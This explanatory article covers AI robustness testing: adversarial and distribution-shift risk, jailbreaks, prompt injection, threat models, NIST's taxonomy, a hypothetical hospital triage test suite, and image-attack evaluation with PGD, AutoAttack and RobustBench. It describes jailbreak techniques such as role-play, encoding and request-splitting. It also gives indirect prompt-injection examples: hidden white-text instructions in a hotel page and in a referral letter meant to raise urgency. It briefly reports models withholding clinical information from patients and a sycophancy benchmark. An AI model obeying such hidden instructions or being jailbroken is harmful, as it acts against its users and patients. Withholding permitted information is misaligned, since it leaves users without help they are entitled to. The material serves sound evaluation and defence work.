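# Standard test suites for AI robustness: adversarial tests and distribution shift benchmarks

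## What robustness means and what turns a benchmark into a standard

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps performing correctly when its inputs are hostile or unlike its training data. Most current AI systems are machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting large numbers of examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a model can be highly accurate on new examples that resemble its training data and still fail on others. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned from clean, sunny-day images and may struggle in the rain. Attackers can also cause failures deliberately. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers defeated a sign-recognition model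 by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

Robustness tests measure these failures under controlled conditions. In an adversarial test, a person or a program looks for inputs that make the model fail. In a distribution shift test, evaluators run the model on data that differ from its training data for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera or a later year. Both concerns also apply to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" under altered inputs or a changed distribution. A model can be stable without being correct if it gives the same wrong answer every time. The definitions that follow are based on correctness rather than stability.

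### Three expected losses

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. A loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer $f(x)$ gets worse. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the expected loss is then just the error rate. A distribution is the source from which examples come, including how often each kind of input and answer turns up. Call the distribution behind the training data $P$. The *ordinary risk* of the model is

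$$R_{\text{ord}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

the average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. They have to be new, because a model that had merely memorised its training examples would do perfectly on those.

Now let the examples come from a different source $Q$, say another hospital or another decade. The *shifted risk* has the same form with $Q$ in place of $P$:

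$$R_{\text{shift}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

Standard training reduces only the ordinary risk. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) states that it offers no protection against a mismatch between $P$ and $Q$.

For the *adversarial risk*, an attacker looks at each input and picks, from a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, the change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

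$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses this form. For images, $\Delta$ is commonly the set of changes that alter each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the allowed changes include leaving the input alone, adversarial risk can never be lower than ordinary risk. Shifted risk can be lower, because the new data may be easier.

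Ordinary and shifted risk are averages, so evaluators can estimate them by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand examples and taking the mean. Tests that add random fog or blur to photographs also measure an average, because nobody chooses the fog to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore class such tests as average-case and attacks as worst-case. Sampling does not work for worst-case risk, which is a maximum. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Testers must search for the failure instead, and an exact search usually takes more computation than any computer can do. Finding a damaging input proves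 the weakness, but failing to find one does not rule it out, because a better search might have succeeded.

### One toy classifier under all three

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task simple enough to work through by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and a classifier has to predict it from a list of numbers, called features. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, which meets the paper's condition that $\eta$ be at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, a single weak feature is nearly worthless as evidence, because the label shifts it by 0.03 while its random variation is about 1.

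One classifier, the *averaging rule*, ignores $x_1$ and answers with the sign of the mean of the weak features. Averaging 10,000 numbers reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the rule is right 99.9% of the time. Another classifier, the *single-feature rule*, answers with the sign of $x_1$ and is right 95% of the time. On ordinary risk alone, the averaging rule is the better choice.

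An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can push each weak feature that far towards the wrong label. This moves their mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging rule's accuracy drops to 0.1%. The same attack can only lower $x_1$ from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change and the single-feature rule's accuracy stays at 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues compare only ordinary and attacked accuracy, but a distribution shift is easy to add to their example. If the classifier moves to a site where the instruments read 0.03 too high on every weak feature, whatever the label, examples labelled $+1$ become even easier for the averaging rule. For examples labelled $-1$, the mean now centres on zero and the rule is right only half the time, so its overall accuracy falls to about 75%. If instead the instruments are accurate but $x_1$ agrees with the label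 only half the time, the single-feature rule, which withstood the attack, does no better than chance, while the averaging rule is still 99.9% accurate.

| Accuracy | Same source as training | Weak features read 0.03 too high | $x_1$ unrelated to the label | Attacker moves each feature by up to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | 99.9% | 75% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Single-feature rule | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |

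No classifier can do well in both the first and last columns on this task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate, not an attacker's change) has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under the attack, so one that reaches 99% ordinary accuracy cannot keep more than 19% under the attack. The theorem concerns an invented distribution and does not establish the same limit for photographs, although the same paper reports a similar pattern in experiments on handwritten digits. This result is reason enough to publish ordinary and attacked accuracy side by side.

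### Four ways for an input to go wrong

An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the image network AlexNet classified correctly and made changes that people could hardly see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their display an ostrich. Random noise does far less harm. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when heavy noise made them barely readable, but it got none right when the digits had small alterations computed for that classifier.

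*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of wildlife monitoring, where biologists train an animal-recognition model on pictures from one set of camera traps and then use it on pictures from new ones. The new data may come from places absent from the training data, as in this example, or from the same places in different proportions. In the second case, a model can do well on average but badly on a group that was rare in training.

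A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give dangerous help that its safeguards (training, filters and monitors) should prevent. As a harmless example, imagine a library assistant that must never reveal how a detective novel ends. It refuses a reader who asks outright, but names the murderer when the same reader asks for a scene in which two retired detectives reminisce about the case. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of role-play as one technique, along with putting the request into a code or a less common language. They say that encoded or translated requests work because they fall outside the model's safety training data but within what the model can understand. Such a jailbreak is a distribution shift that an attacker has picked, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) likewise notes that shifts can arise with or without an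 adversary.

*Prompt injection* is the hiding of instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. An agent here is a model with tools that let it browse, send messages or make bookings. For example, a user asks an agent for the cheapest hotel in town, and one hotel's web page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to recommend that hotel whatever the price. If the agent complies, the attack has succeeded, though the user typed nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use *direct* prompt injection for a user's own attempts to override an application's instructions.

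Jailbreaks and prompt injections both fit the formula for adversarial risk, but $\Delta$ can't be a limit on pixels. Two requests can mean the same thing without sharing any words, so the tester has to write a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a panda with a picture of a bus.

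### Benchmark, suite, standard, law

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. A *test suite* is a collection of benchmarks and attack procedures run together under one protocol. Any research group can publish either. But Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a *standard* as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A testing standard states what must be tested, how, and sometimes what counts as passing.

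An authority can enforce a *legal requirement*, whereas a firm may ignore a standard unless something else obliges it to comply. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, groups standards and regulations together as "normative documents", but they remain separate kinds of document. A standard can still be linked to a legal requirement. For example, those who follow a harmonised European standard gain a legal presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal cites it.

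A glossary can be a standard under Electropedia's definition, so the label alone does not make a robustness test worth much. Among other things, a testing standard can give a suite a fixed protocol. In the toy task above, the averaging rule scores 97.7% if the attacker may move each feature by 0.01, 50% at 0.03 and 0.1% at 0.06. Three developers could each truthfully report a different one of these scores for the same model. A standard would set the attacker's budget and search method. It would also require the report to state what the attacker could do, how the model performed without any attack, and whether the developer had trained on the test conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich already asked researchers to state that last point when using their image benchmark.

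A standard must also specify who may run the test. Carlini and colleagues observed that most papers proposing a defence against adversarial examples soon turned out to be wrong, largely because it is hard to evaluate one's own defence. They advised researchers to try as hard as possible to break their defence once they had finished it. That is a lot to expect of a company selling a product. Testing can be assigned to an accredited laboratory or a public institute, or left to developers, but the choice should be made openly.

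Finally, failing a test under a standard can have more serious consequences than scoring poorly on a public benchmark. A developer with a low benchmark score loses a place on a leaderboard and is perhaps embarrassed, but one that fails a test under a standard can lose a contract or access to a market. These penalties usually come from a law, certification scheme or purchase agreement that refers to the standard, so the same standard can be voluntary for one firm and binding on another.

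The idea of common robustness tests grew out of research on image classifiers. Researchers had shown in 2004 that spammers could craft messages to get past simple filters, but interest grew sharply in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, a group led by Battista Biggio found effective ways to compute adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear models share the weakness, and it introduced an attack that takes a single step of calculation. Researchers proposed many defences, most of which failed, and by 2019 Carlini and colleagues were circulating a checklist for evaluating them. In the same year, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a standardised set of corrupted photographs. Koh and colleagues followed with WILDS, which fixed the data splits and scoring for shifts that occur in real use. Official bodies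 came later and began by defining terms. NIST says its 2025 taxonomy is voluntary and has no force of law. NIST (2026) released the successor draft on 9 November and opened it to comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, and its stated purpose is still to give future standards a common language.

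## Deciding what the suite must cover

Before choosing tests, a suite's builders must decide which system they are testing, who might attack it, and what conditions it will face in ordinary use. In one hypothetical case, a hospital lets patients describe their symptoms to a triage assistant, a commercial language model that a software vendor has trained further on five years of the hospital's adult emergency visits. The assistant asks follow-up questions, opens letters that patients upload, looks up the patient's record and assigns one of five levels of urgency. Filters check its inputs and outputs, and a nurse can override the result.

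### The system under test

Patients use a *deployment configuration*, which combines the language model with the hospital's instructions, the filters, the tools and an access tier that sets what a given class of user may do. Testing the model on its own would be simplest, and most published safety evaluations do this, as Gringras observes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), but patients never use the model on its own. NIST and two US security agencies call the software that gives an agent's model its tools "scaffolding software" in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

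Filters can greatly change a test's results. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried ten published jailbreak techniques on 417 harmful requests. They argue that a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past the input filter, draws a harmful answer from the model, and gets that answer past the output filter. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, one automated technique succeeded on 99% of requests without filters, but on average across six filters, only 4% of its attempts went undetected at both stages. DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts, succeeded on 67% of requests without filters, and the average filter missed 31% of its attempts. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. Tests with filters can also underestimate the risk, because most of these techniques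 target only the model's own training, and an attacker who also tried to fool the filters might do better.

The effect of the scaffold is less uniform. Gringras tested six models, in their February 2026 versions, on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers, but the splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were no longer answering the benchmark's question. The average also obscured opposite effects on different models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

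The hospital is buying one model in one scaffold, and it cannot tell from an average whether that scaffold will raise or lower the model's scores. Bare-model tests may still be enough for most purposes on average, because the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

A model's behavior can also depend on the class of user. Gringras cites IatroBench, a benchmark in which all five models tested gave less information about a clinical case to patients than to physicians. A triage assistant with one tier for patients and another for nurses therefore needs a separate test run for each tier. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* likewise recommends reporting on safeguards for each major deployment configuration.

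Testing the bare model separately is still worthwhile. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the deployed one. It also asks for a version without safety filters, to learn what the model can do if someone bypasses them. A report should state which version produced each result. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes evaluations of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on human performance. For the hospital, an evaluation of human performance would compare nurses who have the assistant with nurses who don't.

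### Writing the threat model

A usable threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals into availability (disrupting the service), integrity (making the system err in the attacker's favour), privacy (obtaining restricted information) and, for generative systems, misuse (getting round the owner's restrictions). At the hospital, one patient may want to jump the queue (integrity), while someone else may want to read a neighbour's medical record (privacy).

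Knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, to *black-box*, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can only send inputs and watch outputs. Access is what the attacker can change. A patient controls the messages and the letters, but a dishonest contractor at the vendor might be able to alter training records. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also separates one-shot attackers from persistent ones who return over many sessions, which matters for any assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

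Threat models often leave out the attacker's budget, although it can decide the result. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a probability of $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, of getting through. With 500 attempts, the probability is over 99%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) assumes an attacker with large computing resources because it aims to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. A hospital will probably want to test with two budgets, a small one to represent a patient who spends an evening trying and a large one to find out how much the defence can withstand.

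The exclusions should be written down as well. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, assumes that attackers cannot see the training data, retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. Those assumptions are reasonable for a patient using the hospital's app but would be wrong for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

A finished entry might describe a patient who wants a higher urgency level than the facts justify, knows only what the app displays, can type messages and upload letters but cannot edit the record, and has thirty attempts in one evening. Changing any part of that entry changes what the score means. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI-controlled machines, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or goals, since a hidden trigger planted in training and a sticker that disrupts a robot's vision pose different risks.

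Evaluators can turn a threat model into test items by using what *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) calls *threat snapshots*. A snapshot records the model's full context at one moment, how the attacker's text enters it, what the attacker wants, and how to decide whether the attack worked. For the triage assistant, that moment could be when it opens a referral letter. The attacker's text is a line in white type, the aim is to move the patient from "routine" to "urgent", and the attack has worked if the recorded level changes. Evaluators can then try hundreds of different lines of white text in the same snapshot.

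### NIST's taxonomy as a checklist

People who list attackers from memory will forget some, so they need to check the list, most conveniently against the NIST taxonomy. Its 2025 edition, AI 100-2, gives every attack class an identifier. For example, indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. A hidden instruction in a letter could stall the assistant, change its verdict or make it leak a record, so a suite needs a separate measure of attack success for each outcome.

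The edition has one index for predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs, and another for generative AI, which produces text or images. The triage assistant does both. *Evasion*, NIST's name for attacks that use adversarial examples, appears only in the predictive index. A hospital that consulted only the generative index because its assistant is a chatbot could overlook the risk that a patient will reword a complaint to get a more urgent rating.

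The taxonomy is only a partial plan for a suite. Vassilev and colleagues leave out both conventional cyberattacks on the computers that run the model and failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. They also don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the model is used.

NIST has revised the document twice since January 2024. For the 2025 edition, it restructured the section on generative AI and added the index. It planned to publish updates annually after that, but the next draft, SP 2400-102, took almost twenty months. According to NIST's release notice, the draft has a new, separate index for attacks on agents. The 2025 edition had only one short section on agents, which described security research on them as still in its early stages. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", but this change in wording doesn't add an attack class.

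According to its abstract, the draft is still organized by type of learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A suite that follows the 2025 edition should therefore mostly need additions rather than a rebuild. The draft may change after the comment period, so for now it makes sense to cite the 2025 identifiers, add rows for agents, and check both against the final text.

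### Listing the operating conditions

Because NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker, the hospital has to draw up its own list of conditions for the shift tests. Engineers of self-driving cars call such a list an *operational design domain*, and theirs covers the roads, speeds and weather in which a car is supposed to work. For the triage assistant, the list would cover who the patients are, where and when they arrive, which language they write in, and which rules the nurses follow to assign urgency. Nurses and admission logs can supply most of this information, and managers know about planned changes, such as the opening of a second site.

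The builders then compare each condition with the training data. Some conditions, like the second site, will be missing, and others will be present in different proportions. Suppose patients over 80 made up 2% of past visits and the assistant misjudges half of them. These errors lower overall accuracy by one percentage point, which nobody may notice. If a care home opens nearby and the share rises to 10%, they lower it by five points. The suite should therefore report accuracy for each group, even groups that are rare today.

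A change of rules needs a different approach. If the hospital starts counting all chest pain as urgent, some old answers become wrong even though the patients are the same, so nurses have to relabel the test cases.

Conditions can combine, and five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations. No hospital has enough cases to test them all. A hospital can instead test each condition separately and add the few pairs that its staff consider dangerous, such as an elderly patient writing in a second language. Some conditions don't belong on the list. The vendor trained the assistant on adults, so it should respond to a child's symptoms by calling a nurse, and the suite should test whether it does.

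### A coverage table

A coverage table has a row for each attack or shift, with columns for the test, data source, metric and owner. The owner keeps the row current and is responsible for any gap, though someone else may run the test. "None accepted" in a cell means that the hospital has no established public benchmark or dataset to use and must create its own.

Vassilev and colleagues list several public benchmarks for jailbreaks, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and name AgentDojo for prompt injection against agents. They list none for poisoning (tampering with training data) or for attacks on availability. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre was still developing agent-hijacking tests with realistic environments and threat models in May 2026. For distribution shifts, Koh and colleagues' WILDS includes hospital data,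 but the data are tissue images, not conversations with patients.

| Attack or shift | Test | Data source | Metric | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient rewords symptoms to gain urgency (NISTAML.022) | None accepted | Past cases that nurses reword without changing the facts | Share of cases whose level rises | Clinical safety lead |
| Jailbreak (NISTAML.018) | HarmBench or JailbreakBench | Their published requests; none accepted for triage | Share of requests that yield harmful help despite the filters | Vendor |
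| Hidden instruction changes the urgency level (NISTAML.015) | AgentDojo, adapted | None accepted; mock letters | Share of letters that change the level | Vendor |
| Hidden instruction leaks a record (NISTAML.015) | AgentDojo, adapted | None accepted; mock records | Share of runs that leak a planted record | Privacy officer |
| Hidden instruction stalls the assistant (NISTAML.015) | None accepted | Mock letters | Added waiting time | Hospital IT |
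| Tampering with training records (NISTAML.013) | None accepted | Copy of the training data with planted cases | Share of targeted cases with a wrong level | Vendor |
| Second hospital site | None accepted | Records from that site | Accuracy at each site | Clinical safety lead |
| More patients over 80 | None accepted | Past records, by age | Accuracy in the worst age group | Clinical safety lead |
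| New triage rules | None accepted | Recent cases that nurses relabel | Accuracy under the new rules | Clinical safety lead |
| Other languages and misspellings | None accepted | The same cases in several versions | Share of cases whose level changes | Vendor |
| Children, outside the intended use | None accepted | Records from a children's clinic | Share of cases that go to a nurse | Clinical safety lead |
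| Patient asks instead of a clinician | IatroBench, adapted | Its clinical cases | Difference in information given | Clinical safety lead |

Eight of the twelve rows have no accepted test, and three more have a test but no accepted data for triage. The hospital should fill these gaps with its own tests, although it won't be able to compare those results with other hospitals' results. For the first row, it must also decide what counts as an attack. We include only changes of wording, because if a patient lies about the facts, the assistant may be no more able to detect it than a nurse on the telephone.

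### One suite for all, or one for each sector

Every hospital, bank and school could draw up such a table. A *horizontal* suite would apply the same tests to AI systems in all of them, while a *sector* suite would serve one field, such as emergency medicine.

The argument for a horizontal suite is that attacks have much in common. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the same techniques for getting round a model's restrictions often work across models and kinds of misuse. Many products also share a few underlying models, so one weakness can affect them all. With a common suite, testers would only need to find it once, and a vendor that sells to both hospitals and banks would not have to pay for two sets of jailbreak tests. Skilled attackers are also scarce, and a small sector may not be able to hire any.

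However, the harm depends on the use. An attack success rate of 1% may be tolerable for an assistant that recommends films, but not for one that can send a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue. Applications also have their own points of entry for attacks, such as the uploaded letters here. The shift rows are even more specific to the hospital. A general suite would not normally include the opening of a care home, so a good score on it could give a hospital false confidence about its older patients.

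A workable middle course is to combine a common core with additions for each sector. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a review of public filings to NIST, found that the most frequent requests included a standard depth of assessment and an agent-specific "profile" or "overlay", meaning a set of additions to a general framework. Sectors could have overlays too. The core could hold the jailbreak and injection procedures, the attackers' budgets and the report format, while each sector's overlay supplied its own data, operating conditions and limits on acceptable harm. For the triage assistant, most of the attack rows would draw on the core and nearly all the shift rows on the medical overlay. The overlay would take longer to write because most of its rows have no accepted test to start from.

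## Testing image classifiers against attack

Robustness testing methods are closest to settled for attacks that make tiny changes to images. Researchers mostly use the same images, attack budgets and attack software, and compare scores on one public leaderboard. They converged on these methods around 2020, seven years after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, and after many defences had failed soon after publication.

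### Searching inside a budget

The usual test set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The attacker knows the whole model and may change each number by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. The pictures within that limit form an *$\ell_\infty$ ball* around the original, because the $\ell_\infty$ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single number.

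Nobody can try them all. Even an attacker who only ever moved each number up or down by the full eight steps would have $2^{3072}$ pictures to choose from. The standard attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), therefore follows the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each number. It needs a loss that varies smoothly, since a plain count of errors stays flat until the answer flips. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Each step is

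$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

The sign keeps only the direction of the gradient for each number, $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $P_S$ moves any number outside the ball to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\eta = 2$. If raising the value keeps increasing the loss, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108. The single-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is this formula with one step of size $\varepsilon$.

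The most durable defence, *adversarial training*, uses the same procedure. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) called adversarial training one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

### Why strong-looking defences fell

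PGD works only if following the gradient leads to pictures that the classifier gets wrong. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of those pictures, which researchers call *gradient masking*. This can happen by accident. If a two-class classifier scores the right class 3 higher than the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of about 5%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the answer for any picture, but it raises the lead to 300 and cuts the wrong class's probability to about $e^{-300}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is also zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this fault. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective against it.

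Other defences rounded the input to a few levels, added random noise, or solved an optimisation problem inside the classifier. Attackers got round each of them by substituting a smooth function for the rounding step when computing the gradient, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or computing an adversarial image on a similar model and using it against the defended one. The developers had often tested their defences only with published attacks at default settings. Carlini and colleagues object that researchers had tuned those settings against earlier defences, so the attacks had a good chance of failing against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

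Their 2019 checklist covers the mistakes behind these failures. They ask researchers to state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, attack the complete defence with methods adapted to it, and report accuracy when there is no attack. They also ask researchers to release code and trained models. An earlier team that re-examined one conference's defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

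Much of the rest of the checklist tests the attack itself. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and a larger budget should always raise the success rate, eventually to 100%. Methods that use gradients should beat those that don't, and doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty. The checklist also calls for combining attacks picture by picture. If two attacks fool the classifier on different halves of the pictures, reporting either result alone gives an accuracy of 50% when the correct figure is zero.

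Carlini and colleagues warned that the items in their guidelines were "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following them blindly could do harm. Croce and Hein later found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without expert tuning for every new defence.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with nothing for the tester to adjust once the budget $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. They start with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and check progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the search has stalled, they halve the step and resume from the best image found so far.

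One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist masking, the *difference of logits ratio*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score among the other classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100 too, so the loss doesn't change and the trick described above has no effect. AutoAttack runs a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10.

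The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's tests.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
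|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Level-set training | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Altered training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The four attacks roughly agree on the first model. A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked the last model far above the first, although the last model has no robustness. FAB failed completely against the k-winners-take-all model, which passes on only its strongest internal signals, while the gradient-free Square Attack did best.

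Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, all without random components. They measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported for every model but one, whose result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. Thirteen models scored more than 10 points below their reported accuracy, and eight scored more than 30 points below. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

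### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce et al., 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so the organisers can run the test themselves. They mark an entry as unverified if they have only its developers' own results.

They also exclude three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that involve randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop to reach an answer. These designs usually make attacks harder to run without making the model more robust, and testing them properly takes custom work that is hard to standardise. The rule is sensible for a research competition, but a hospital or regulator can hardly copy it, because a product that is difficult to test may still be on the market. The rule also excludes a popular family of defences that use an image generator to clean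 each picture before classifying it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work in which these defences collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly.

AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some entries that obey the rules. The k-winners-take-all paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. The software now automates one of the 2019 checks by printing a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The leaderboard also accepts adapted attacks from outsiders and ranks each model by its lowest known score.

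When RobustBench launched, its best CIFAR-10 model had 59.53% accuracy under attack and 89.69% without one. In April 2026, the top model had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% without one, after training with 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary model on the same list scores 94.78% without an attack and 0.0% under it. MeanSparse had reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adapted attack reduced this to 73.10% and moved it from first place to second. No entry on the list is newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

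RobustBench reports each model's standard and robust accuracy, but seldom shows how the same network performs without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. Where a standard accuracy was available for exactly the same architecture, the defended models' standard accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 (8/255 budget), 8.5 points lower on ImageNet and 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100. A buyer who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer an undefended model because of this difference.

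A good score against attacks does not carry over to every other kind of disturbance. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* entry, a standard model classified 74.4% of heavily fogged pictures correctly, while three attack-resistant models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. According to the same documentation, adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption.

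### Can the tests be trusted?

The same attack can be much weaker in one software library than in another. A leaderboard with one official copy of AutoAttack avoids this problem, but other testers face it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presented AttackBench, which ranks attacks instead of models. It ran 102 attacks against nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack had the same query limit, which counted both the model's answers and its gradient calculations.

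AttackBench scores an attack by plotting the model's accuracy as the budget grows and comparing that curve with one drawn from the best result any attack achieved at each budget. The closer the two curves, the higher the score, up to 100%. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A standard that named only the attack would therefore let a developer pick the weaker version, perhaps unknowingly. Because the score compares each attack only with the best of the 102 tried, it cannot reveal a weakness that all of them missed.

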